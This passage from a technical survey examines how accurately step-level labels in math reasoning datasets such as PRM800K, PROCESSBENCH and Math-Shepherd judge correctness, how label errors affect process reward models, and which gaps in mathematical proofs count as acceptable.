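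The true error rate could also be higher than the test results suggest, because researchers choose gold questions whose answers they can defend. Uesato and colleagues, for example, used only solutions on which three team members agreed. Labelers will usually do better on such questions than on solutions the researchers would argue about. The hidden questions in later generations help with a different problem, which is that labelers may get careless after the initial test.

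Estimating the error rate of the released labels would require better judges to relabel a random sample of the steps without seeing the original labels. The unfiltered release is a partial substitute, since it contains the answers to the quality control questions. OpenAI gave every labeler the same questions, so anyone can calculate how often labelers agreed on them.

### Voting among experts

For PROCESSBENCH, Zheng and colleagues used fewer solutions and better-qualified annotators. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial before they could start. They had the reference solutions, but the team still told them to check every step of the model's solution.

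Three experts labeled each solution, either marking its first error or judging it correct. If their verdicts differed, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. It discarded solutions that still had no three matching verdicts, about 30% of the total.

Zheng and colleagues report how many experts they needed for the solutions they kept:

| Problem set | Flawed solutions: first three agreed | Flawed solutions: five needed | Correct solutions: first three agreed | Correct solutions: five needed |
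|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Experts found it much easier to agree that a solution was correct than to agree on where a flawed one first went wrong. This is partly because they can call a solution correct in only one way, but can place the first error in a nine-step solution at any of the nine steps. Even on grade-school problems, the first three experts disagreed on a third of the flawed solutions.

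The team needed five experts for about 15% of the 3,400 solutions, and for more than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. In each case, two of the five disagreed with the final label. A program that gives the same verdict as those two gets no credit for it.

### The effect of discarding disputed solutions

All the percentages in the table leave out the discarded solutions. Across the four problem sets, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that the team kept. They can't have agreed on any solution that the team discarded for lack of three matching votes. If the 3,400 kept solutions are 70% of those labeled, the experts labeled about 4,860 in total, and the first three agreed on only about 46% of them. The exact share depends on the discard rate, for which Zheng and colleagues give only an approximate overall figure.

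It makes sense to discard disputed solutions from a benchmark, since it would be unfair to mark a program wrong on a solution that five experts couldn't settle. But the remaining solutions are easier to judge than the ones that models actually write. The rule also removes some solutions that every expert considers flawed. If two experts place the first error at step 3, two at step 4 and one at step 6, the team discards the solution because they disagree about the location. Flawed solutions in PROCESSBENCH therefore tend to have an error that is easy to locate, and a program's score on them probably overstates how well it would do on all flawed solutions.

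Dropping annotators, as Uesato and colleagues did, is easier to defend than discarding disputed solutions. The four annotators they dropped had mostly made real mistakes, and solutions to similar problems stayed in the data. Both practices raise the reported agreement, but discarding solutions also changes what the dataset contains.

Zheng and colleagues also discarded solutions whose final answer didn't match the reference but in which the experts found no error. These made up less than 1% and were mostly for olympiad problems. Either the experts had missed an error, the reference answer was wrong, or the model that compared the answers had made a mistake. The low number suggests that the experts rarely failed to find any error in solutions with wrong answers, but they had the reference answer in front of them and knew that something had to be wrong. The number doesn't measure how many errors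 they missed in solutions with right answers, where they had no such hint.

### Repeated review of olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used review instead of voting. The Salesforce team hired 52 annotators through a company called Turing. The introduction calls the annotators "PhD-level math experts", but the appendix says 35 of the 52 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

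In a pilot, the Salesforce team labeled three solutions itself, went through samples with the annotators, and revised the instructions. Annotators then labeled the 200 solutions in batches while the team made spot checks. The annotators had the official solutions as a reference and kept judging steps after the first error. According to Turing's *Evaluating Olympiad-Grade Math Reasoning for Salesforce AI Research*, they also wrote a short justification for each verdict. Every solution went through one round of labeling and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. Of the 1,860 steps, 1,080 were labeled correct and 780 incorrect.

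With this procedure, a solution can stay in the dataset even if annotators initially disagree about it, which is an advantage over PROCESSBENCH. However, Pandit and colleagues had already removed 40 of the 240 solutions, which came from three models solving 80 problems each. The removed solutions included those with a few long, dense steps, which are probably among the hardest to label. The team removed these because of their format, before anyone had judged whether they were correct.

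It is unclear how much three rounds of review add. Pandit and colleagues call them "independent agreement checks", but they also say that reviewers checked existing annotations for correctness and compliance with the guidelines. A reviewer is more likely to accept a verdict after reading someone else's justification for it than to reach the same verdict alone. Three reviews of the same label are therefore weaker evidence than labels from three experts who each work from scratch, as in PROCESSBENCH.

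Annotators could also use language models. This may have helped them find errors, but it creates a problem for a dataset meant to test language models. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers at judging steps, accepted 21% of the steps that the annotators had marked incorrect. If an annotator missed a subtle error because a similar model had accepted the step, the wrong label would later count in favor of every model that makes the same mistake.

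The 2025 paper doesn't report how often the reviewers changed a label. That number would give a rough estimate of how accurately a single trained annotator labels an olympiad proof in the first round, with the final labels as the answer key. It wouldn't count errors that all four rounds missed.

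## Errors found in public step-label datasets

Screening, voting and review take place before a dataset is released. To find out how many wrong labels remain, auditors have to relabel a random sample of steps without seeing the original labels, then settle the disagreements. The share of original labels found to be wrong is an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset.

### How an audit works

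Auditors have to apply the dataset's own labeling convention. If a PRM800K labeler followed the manual and rated a true step Bad because it needed pen and paper, an auditor who checked only whether steps are true would wrongly report a mistake. But a Great rating for a step with a wrong multiplication is a label error.

Suppose an expert relabels 400 steps and disagrees with 24 of the original labels. Because the expert makes mistakes too, a second expert reviews those 24 steps, seeing both labels without knowing which is the original, and decides that the original is wrong in 8 cases. The estimated error rate is 8/400, or 2%, rather than the 6% that the first expert's labels alone would give.

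A different sample of 400 steps would probably give a slightly different number. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the estimated rate and n is the number of steps. Here it gives 0.6% to 3.4%. The formula is inaccurate with so few errors, and Wilson's interval, which works better for small counts, gives 1.0% to 3.9%. So an audit of this size could show that the error rate is probably below 5%, but it couldn't tell 2% from 3%.

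The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the first expert and the original labeler overlook the same error, they agree, and the second expert never sees the step. The audit will therefore tend to miss errors that are hard to spot. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, so it is best to sample only one step from each solution.

### From wrong steps to wrong solutions

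An error rate of 2% sounds low, but a ten-step solution has ten labels that could be wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors are independent, all n labels of a solution are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ:

| Wrong step labels | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 14% | 47% | 22% | 5% |

In practice, errors cluster in difficult solutions, which leaves more solutions with no wrong labels. Suppose that each solution has ten labels and that 2% of all labels are wrong, all in the hardest fifth of the solutions. Each label in that fifth has a 10% chance of being wrong, so about 35% of those solutions have no wrong labels. Including the other four fifths, about 87% of all solutions have no wrong labels, compared with 82% if the errors are independent.

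First-error labeling also causes clusters of wrong labels. Under the convention of Uesato and colleagues, an annotator who places the first error three steps too late mislabels three steps in a row.

### Audits of human labels

Many teams train reward models on PRM800K, but no independent audit of it appears to have been published. The closest thing is a filter that *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used to prepare training data. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, checked whether each step that OpenAI's labelers had rated −1 had a mathematical error, was inconsistent with earlier steps, or failed to advance the solution. The filter dropped any step in which the model found none of these problems.

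Some of the dropped steps are probably mislabeled. In others, the model may have missed a mistake that the labeler caught, or may have accepted a true step that the manual requires labelers to reject. Someone would have to read the dropped steps to know how common each case is. The filter doesn't apply to positive labels, so it can't find a mistake that a labeler overlooked.

No outside group appears to have relabeled PROCESSBENCH either, so the best evidence about its labels is still the agreement among the original experts. Model scores give a rough upper limit on the label error rate. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report that OpenAI's o1-mini found the labeled first error in 88.9% of the flawed grade-school solutions and 74.8% of the flawed solutions from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A model can match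 a wrong label only by making the same mistake. Unless that happened often, at most about 11% of the first set of labels and 25% of the second are wrong. The true rates are probably much lower, since most of the mismatches are likely o1-mini's own mistakes.

PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model introduced particular kinds of error into existing solutions, and people then verified the results. Pala and colleagues say that people checked only a subset of the data. Neither description includes an error rate.

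The location of a planted error is known in advance, but the labels can be wrong if the altered step is still true, or if the change breaks a later step that nobody marks. Some error categories are also matters of convention. For example, PRMBench tests whether a reward model notices redundant steps, which an annotator for PROCESSBENCH would normally accept.

### Audits of continuation-based labels

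Automatic labels have been checked more, mostly by the people who make them. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand and compared their labels with continuation-based ones. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, 86% of the automatic labels matched. The mismatch rate is therefore 14%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 20%. At 14%, a five-step solution has about a 47% chance of having every step labeled correctly, if the errors are independent.

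The labels in the Math-Shepherd dataset could be less accurate than the audited ones. Wang and colleagues made the dataset's labels with a smaller model, LLemma-7B, and eight continuations per step. In the audit, larger models gave better labels, and accuracy fell when the number of continuations rose above four. The models had also been trained on the audited grade-school problems. When Wang and colleagues removed those problems from the training data, the labels got markedly worse, so labels for new problems would probably be worse too.

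Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, repeated the check with their own version of the method. They compared continuation-based labels with hand labels on small samples of 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 solutions to the harder MATH problems. The two agreed on 87.3% of the GSM8K steps and 76.4% of the MATH steps.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked continuation-based labels against the human labels in PRM800K's test set. With seven Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, the labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps. The largest model, with 63.1%, did slightly worse than one with 1.5 billion parameters. PRM800K is an unusually hard test, however, because OpenAI selected solutions that had fooled its reward model.

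Step labels are also used outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 450 step labels for a software-testing task and corrected 46.

| Check | Sample | Answer key | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 160 GSM8K steps | hand labels | 86% |
| Rizvi and colleagues | 30 GSM8K solutions | hand labels | 87.3% |
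| Rizvi and colleagues | 56 MATH solutions | hand labels | 76.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | PRM800K test steps | PRM800K labels | 61.0–66.5% |
| *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* | 450 software-testing steps | reviewers' corrections | 89.8% |

The software reviewers saw the automatic labels and corrected those they considered inconsistent, so they may have missed some mistakes. The three mathematical checks suggest that labels get worse as problems get harder, though the models and answer keys also differ.

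A label that differs from a human label is not always an error, because Wang and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, and a false step has that potential if the model can repair it. But reward models are supposed to judge correctness, and by that standard some of the labels must be wrong. Yang and colleagues had two models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, write continuations for the same 1,000 solutions. The resulting labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less often in longer solutions. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so one of the two labels is wrong on the other 21%. The two models' error rates therefore average at least 10.5%.

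Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues excluded some classes of steps that Lean had rejected, because an audit of one such class found the mathematics sound in 26 of 30 cases.

### Why continuation-based labels fail in both directions

A continuation-based label can be good for a false step because the model recovers, and bad for a true one because it fails later.

One solution in Wang and colleagues' paper contains a false step that doesn't change the answer. An arithmetic sequence starts with 18, and the sum of its first six terms equals the sum of its first seven. The solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between consecutive terms, but the correct sum is 108 + 15d. Because the two sums are equal, the seventh term, 18 + 6d, must be 0, so d is −3 whatever the first six terms add up to. The solution gets both d and the thirteenth term, −18, right.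 Wang and colleagues present the solution as correct, and their reward model gave the false step a score of 0.85.

The number of continuations has opposite effects on good labels for false steps and bad labels for true ones. Suppose that a model repairs a certain false step in 30% of its attempts, and solves a hard problem from a certain true step in 5%. With the rule that one success is enough, the chance of a good label is:

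| Step | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, repaired 30% of the time | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |
| True, followed up 5% of the time | 19% | 34% | 56% |

Sampling more continuations from a step makes a true step more likely to get a good label, but it can also make a good label almost certain for a false step. This may be why label accuracy fell in Wang and colleagues' audit when they used more than four continuations per step. The audit used GSM8K problems, which are easy, so few true steps needed the extra continuations. Wang and colleagues also suspect that false steps with good labels caused the drop.

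Whether the labels place the first error too early or too late depends on the model as well as on the problem. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had four small models write eight continuations for every step in PROCESSBENCH, then compared the first step from which no continuation succeeded with the first error marked by experts. It also measured how often each model could solve the problem from scratch. The labels placed the error too early mostly on problems that the model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, late labels were mostly on problems it usually solved, because it could repair early mistakes until there were too many. For the Llama model, late labels were spread more evenly across problems. Most of the misplaced errors were close to the true position.

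Rizvi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with continuation-based labels from Llama 3 8B. Steps labeled good were usually correct, and over 80% of incorrect steps were labeled bad. The labels were less accurate on correct steps, some of which were labeled bad, as one would expect from a small model that often fails to finish MATH problems.

Researchers have tried to fix both problems. Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate required for a good label from more than one in eight up to more than seven in eight, and their reward models got worse with each increase. Ding and colleagues instead divide the success rate from a step by the model's success rate from scratch, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time from scratch and 20% of the time from a certain step, the step gets 0.8 instead of 0.2. This adjusts for hard problems but doesn't help with repaired mistakes.

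Xie and colleagues had a small Qwen model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question, and they counted those that did as failures. This raised the share of labels that matched PRM800K's human labels from 61–67% to 67–71%. Self-correction therefore explains some of the mismatches, but about 30% of the labels still disagreed with the human ones. These probably include true steps that the models couldn't continue successfully, corrections that the checking model missed, and steps on which PRM800K's convention is stricter.

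Some methods save effort by skipping the continuations for solutions that have the right answer. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) marks every step of such a solution as correct. It uses MATH problems, for which Zheng and colleagues found a flawed step in 18.8% of right-answer solutions. The share may be higher in Han and colleagues' data, because they pick the right-answer solutions that their models were least certain about. Ding and colleagues take the same shortcut only for problems that the model usually solves, where they found the fewest undetected errors.

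### What wrong labels do to reward models

The strongest evidence that bad labels hurt reward models comes from relabeling the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues, from the Alibaba team that built PROCESSBENCH, labeled 860,000 solutions twice, once with continuations and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels, and two more on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K.

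The PROCESSBENCH score in the next table is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the reward model finds the labeled first error and the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts every solution scores 0. The last column shows how often the reward model, choosing among eight solutions, picks one with the right final answer, averaged over seven problem sets.

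| Training labels | Training samples | PROCESSBENCH score | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows differ only in their labels, and the model-judged labels gave a clearly better PROCESSBENCH score. Their advantage comes from the hard problems. The continuation-based labels scored higher on GSM8K (74.0 compared with 60.9) but lower on Omni-MATH (19.8 compared with 36.1). The reward model trained on the continuation-based labels also accepted only 41% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, while the one trained on the model-judged labels accepted 97%. These results would be expected if the continuation-based method had mislabeled many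 correct steps in hard problems.

The reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels accepted 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found the first error in only 7% of the flawed ones.

A reward model trained on labels that mark a wrong step correct when a lucky recovery follows should miss errors in solutions with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 514 PROCESSBENCH solutions from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH that contain an error but reach the right answer. Their reward model trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in 9.6%, 4.3% and 1.2% of them, respectively, and the one trained on PRM800K in 50.0%, 31.7% and 28.2%.

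The four reward models performed about the same at choosing among eight solutions, and none did better than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test checks only the final answer. A reward model can therefore lose points for correctly rejecting a flawed solution that has the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the step scores together for every model, although the last step's score alone works better for continuation-based labels.

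Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions, about 40% of the 860,000, for which the continuations and the model judge agreed on the position of the first error. A reward model trained on this smaller set did much better on PROCESSBENCH than one trained on all the continuation-based labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model-judged labels. The same filtering cut a larger collection from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Yes-or-no labels and fractions such as 5/8 worked about equally well before filtering, but yes-or-no labels were clearly better after it, perhaps because a fraction lowers the label of a correct step whenever the model happens to fail later. The reward model they released after filtering scored 73.5 on PROCESSBENCH.

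Consensus filtering can't remove errors that both methods make. It also favors solutions whose first error is easy to locate, as the voting rule for PROCESSBENCH did. This shared bias may help explain why the filtered data worked so well on that benchmark in particular.

Xie and colleagues trained two reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both on the same 128,000 solutions. The first used ordinary continuation-based labels, and the second used labels that left repaired mistakes out of the count. The first scored 30.4 on PROCESSBENCH and the second 44.3. When used to pick one of eight solutions, the first got 71.5% of answers right and the second 74.7%, compared with 72.7% for a single attempt by the model that wrote the solutions.

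Xie and colleagues also used the reward model to correct its own training data. When its prediction differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the prediction, then trained again. This raised the score to 57.4 and the share of right answers to 75.9%, about the same as taking the most common answer (75.8%). They justify the method by saying that few wrong labels remain after the first correction, but their own comparison with PRM800K still shows about 30% mismatches, which seems inconsistent with that claim. If the reward model makes the same kinds of errors as its labels, this training could reinforce them.

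### Human labels against automatic ones

In the Alibaba comparison, training on PRM800K gave the best PROCESSBENCH score with the fewest samples, even though all its problems come from MATH. The human labels may explain this result, but PRM800K also differs from the automatically labeled sets in its problems and in the model that wrote the solutions. As with LeanPRM, part of the gap could also come from the labeling convention, because PROCESSBENCH measures agreement with human annotators who mark the first error, and PRM800K is the only one of the four training sets labeled that way.

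Other comparisons favor automatic labels. Wang and colleagues found that on MATH, reward models trained on Math-Shepherd chose better solutions than those trained on PRM800K. They suggest two reasons other than label quality. Math-Shepherd was four times as large, and its solutions came from open models like the ones in the test, while GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. Yang and colleagues tested reward models on solutions longer than those in either training set. The model trained on Math-Shepherd chose a correct answer for 75.8% of MATH problems, compared with 71.2% for the one trained on PRM800K, but the two had the same F1 score for judging single steps.

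Ding and colleagues claim to surpass PRM800K with fewer than 200,000 automatically labeled solutions from small models. Their model scored 59.1 on PROCESSBENCH, compared with 19.9 without their corrections. A Qwen reward model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 according to Zhang and colleagues and 58.5 according to Pala and colleagues. The lead over PRM800K is therefore about as large as the difference between two reports of nearly the same baseline.

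The training method can matter as much as the labels. Pala and colleagues took PRM800K, filtered the negative steps as described above, and trained their model to name the kind of error before scoring the step. This raised the PROCESSBENCH score to 65.2, 6.7 points above the ordinary PRM800K model. Adding about 55,000 solutions with continuation-based labels raised it to 69.5. They kept only the added labels that a reasoning model confirmed, so the gain doesn't show that raw continuation-based labels are as good as human ones.

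Differences in model size also complicate comparisons. Rizvi and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 40,500 automatically labeled solutions, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K. Both accepted 84% to 90% of the correct solutions from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, but the smaller model found the first error in 11% to 16% of the flawed ones, compared with 30% to 48% for the larger. Rizvi and colleagues call their model competitive because it needs so little data, which is fair for its results on correct solutions.

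None of these teams trained two otherwise identical reward models on the same solutions, one with human labels and the other with labels from continuations. PRM800K would make this comparison fairly easy, since its solutions already have human labels and a program could add the continuations.

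## Which gaps a proof may leave

Step labels are often hardest to settle when a step is true but the solution doesn't show why it follows. Every proof that people write for one another has such gaps, at almost every line, and a judge has to decide which to accept.

### Why proofs have gaps

A formal proof has no gaps, because it is a list of statements in an artificial language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Nobody could read ordinary mathematics written this way. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, wrote that even the tiniest proof at the start of its *Theory of Sets* would take several hundred signs.

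A standard proof that √2 is irrational starts by assuming the opposite, so that a² = 2b² for some whole numbers a and b with no common factor. Hardy and Wright write in their textbook that a² is then even "and therefore a is even", without explaining the second step. A reader can check it by supposing that a is odd and writing it as 2k + 1, since its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is then odd too. Most mathematicians don't need this explanation, and a first-year student might take a minute to work it out.

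In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that authors omit steps because they publish a proof to communicate an argument, and full detail gets in the way. Readers can supply the missing steps from knowledge they share with the author.

Learning how much to leave out takes practice. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, by Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen, follows a PhD student who wrote a very detailed first draft of a research paper. He knew the subject well but had never written for mathematicians, and he and his supervisor revised the draft over two years.

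*Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) uses the education researcher Gila Hanna's distinction between formal proofs, which follow the rules of logic, and acceptable proofs, which satisfy qualified mathematicians. Philosophers disagree about whether the notion of an acceptable proof depends on that of a formal proof.

### Expanding a proof into a formal one

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane thought that it does. He described a proof in practice as a sketch with enough detail for a routine translation into a formal proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view and reconstructs the argument for it. In brief, the premises are:

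1. Trained readers check a step by breaking it into inferences that they recognize at once as instances of rules they have learned.
2. They learned each of those rules by deriving it from simpler ones, starting from basic logic and a few accepted facts.
3. A formal system can reproduce the basic logic and those facts.

It follows that if trained readers have correctly judged a proof to be rigorous, someone could expand it into a formal proof.

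In the √2 example, a reader who has already proved that n is even whenever n² is even can use that result as a rule and accept the step immediately. Anyone else has to find the short argument about odd numbers. Either reader could break the step into smaller ones, down to the axioms.

Hamami also sets two conditions for an acceptable gap. The method for filling it must be common knowledge among people in the field, and they must be able to fill it in a reasonable time. A proof isn't rigorous if it relies on an unproved lemma that a typical reader would need a few days to prove, even if the lemma is true.

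The logician John Alan Robinson objected in 1997 that translating a proof into formal language is far from routine, because it often takes ingenuity and can feel like a new mathematical problem. Hamami replies that "routine" here means that an algorithm could do the translation, which doesn't imply that the work is easy.

That reply saves the view but makes it less useful for judging gaps. An algorithm that lists every possible formal proof will eventually find one for any provable statement, so if an algorithm only had to exist, a proof could omit almost any provable claim. Hamami's two conditions, both about readers, are what exclude the lemma that takes days. So even on the standard view, which gaps are acceptable depends on the audience.

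Fenner Tanswell raised another difficulty in 2015. One informal proof can lead to several formal proofs that aren't equivalent, and it is unclear which of them makes the informal proof correct. Hamami answers that the relevant formal proofs are those the translation produces. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) questions whether it makes sense to speak of the formal proof that corresponds to an informal one, as the whole dispute assumes.

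Some gaps can't be filled just by adding steps where the text stops. A proof about two different numbers a and b may begin, "Without loss of generality, let a be greater than b." Burgess and De Toffoli point out in *What is Mathematical Rigor?* that this step often relies on an observation about the proof itself, namely that it would still work if the two letters were switched.

Hamami acknowledges that the standard view is weakest in its description of how people check proofs, because this is an empirical claim that needs evidence. An obvious objection to the second premise is that mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, so the literature may contain the chain back to the axioms even if no one reader knows all of it.

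### Satisfying the intended readers

The topologist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas and can fill gaps and correct errors when asked, rather than because they check formal arguments. On this account, an author may leave a gap if the people who understand the subject could fill it on request.

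Thurston proved a large part of the geometrization conjecture, which describes the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. His arguments relied on ways of thinking that few other topologists had learned, and he spent years teaching them through lectures and notes. An omission that was harmless for his students could stop an equally able outsider, so by Thurston's standard, the same text can be adequate for some readers but not others.

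De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, defines a proof as a correct deductive argument from accepted premises that is also shareable, meaning that people with the right training could grasp its content and its supposed correctness. The written version may leave gaps. It may even contain small mistakes that are easy to fix, since otherwise much of the accepted literature wouldn't count as proof.

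De Toffoli defends this account by starting from the premise that even careful mathematicians make mistakes. The community needs to be able to find and correct these mistakes, and it can do so only if other people can follow the argument. De Toffoli concludes that a mathematician who wants to justify a result must have an argument that others could examine.

De Toffoli tests the account on Dehn's lemma, a result in topology. Max Dehn published an argument for it in 1910, and other mathematicians used the lemma to prove further results. In 1929, Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap in the argument, and nobody had a correct proof until 1957. Dehn's argument was shareable and widely accepted but wrong, so it was never a proof. De Toffoli calls it a "simil-proof", an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts, and thinks that Dehn was still justified in believing his result.

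A verdict of "correct" means that a grader checked a simil-proof and accepted it, but the grader may be wrong about whether it is a proof.

Standards for which gaps are acceptable also change. Mathematicians accepted Gauss's 1799 proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra. According to a history that De Toffoli quotes, modern scholars tend to find as many holes in it as in d'Alembert's earlier attempt, which Gauss's proof was supposed to improve on.

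### Gaps that the author hasn't filled

An author may omit steps without having worked them out, though readers normally assume otherwise. As *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) explains, Fallis calls a gap enthymematic if the author worked through the details and left them out, and untraversed if the author did not check every step. Sometimes no mathematician has checked them all, which makes the gap "universally untraversed".

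Fallis's argument from communication justifies only enthymematic gaps, because an author can't save the reader time by leaving out details that nobody has worked out. The case for tolerating other gaps has to rest on experience. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) looked for such evidence by interviewing mathematicians about how they referee papers, and found that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach print. Universally untraversed gaps, whose details nobody has worked out, do occur in published proofs, but Andersen considers them "quite innocent".

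This is reassuring, but it relies on authors with good judgment about what they can safely skip, and on referees who look hard at suspicious places. Journals usually send a paper to a single referee, who doesn't check every line.

Fallis also describes a worse problem, in which the claim doesn't follow in the way the author had in mind. This is an error rather than a gap in the sense used here, but readers may find it hard to tell the two apart. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that Shinichi Mochizuki's argument for the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, fails in this way at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki disputes this. De Toffoli notes that many mathematicians now see serious gaps in the argument, while others say that hardly anyone has the training to understand it.

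Accounts based on readers work poorly in such cases, because a defender can always reply that the critics are the wrong audience. Under the standard view, a critic can at least ask for the disputed step to be expanded.

Disputes of this kind also arise over ordinary papers. Greiffenhagen conducted 95 interviews with journal editors and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters for *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. Referees and editors sometimes disagree about whether an argument is a proof, particularly about whether its gaps are substantial.

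### Experiments on mathematicians

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. The argument finds the integral of 1/x. The usual formula for integrating powers of x fails for the power −1, so the argument uses the formula for other powers k and then lets k approach −1. With definite integrals, the idea is:

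∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) → ln x as k → −1

The result is correct, but the argument assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which isn't true in general. It is true here because tᵏ converges uniformly to 1/t between 1 and x as k → −1, and a mathematician could add this justification in a minute.

About a quarter of the participants judged the argument valid, and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident. Inglis and colleagues then showed participants who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most didn't change their minds. The researchers conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

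The most informative result is that these participants kept their verdict after the problem was pointed out. They seem to have thought that the argument didn't need to address it, since they should have changed their verdict if they had only overlooked it.

The experiment is also some evidence against Hamami's description of how readers judge proofs. The missing justification is common knowledge among analysts and quick to supply, so the argument should meet both of his conditions, yet most participants rejected it. However, they judged an undergraduate-level argument without knowing who it was for, so some may have considered what a student should have written, and others whether a colleague could repair it.

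Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but agreed strongly that the arguments using standard methods of inference were valid. They regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

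Weber and Czocher argue that mathematicians share standards for typical proofs but differ on unusual methods. The calculus argument doesn't quite fit, since it contains neither a picture nor a computer calculation, but it does use a limit in an unusual way. Both studies are compatible with the idea that people disagree when they have no settled custom for a kind of step. Neither can show how often such steps occur, because the researchers chose the arguments.

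### Rules for grading machine proofs

A team that grades thousands of proofs can't leave each judge to decide what a competent reader would tolerate. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote guidelines for the Open Proof Corpus, whose judges had to mark each proof as correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five of the seven points that olympiad graders can give. The guidelines list three flaws that cost only one point:

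- a small computational mistake that is easy to fix
- a missed edge case that is easy to settle
- a skipped step that follows without much reasoning or manual work

Judges had to reject a proof if it called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra (even if it described the method), or extended a pattern to the general case without proving it.

Whether a skipped step "follows without much reasoning" or isn't immediately obvious depends on the judge. To clarify such cases, the team ran a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, about 35% of them twice, and then revised the instructions.

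The guidelines also required judges to assume that a model that called a step trivial didn't know how to derive it, because the team had told the models not to skip steps. A referee often gives a human author the benefit of the doubt on the same omission.

The grading software also drew judges' attention to gaps. For most of the project, it showed them a list of up to four possible problems that o4-mini had found in the proof. The team had instructed o4-mini to flag every step that the proof called trivial, even if it really was. To check whether the list biased the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judges' agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts in the periods with and without the list, and found no significant difference.

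Instructions for model graders often separate errors from gaps. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, had the model check its own proofs and label each problem it found as one of the following:

- A critical error breaks the logical chain, for example through a false statement or an invalid inference. The verifier stops checking whatever depends on the error, but still checks independent parts, such as other cases.
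- A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier assumes the conclusion and continues.

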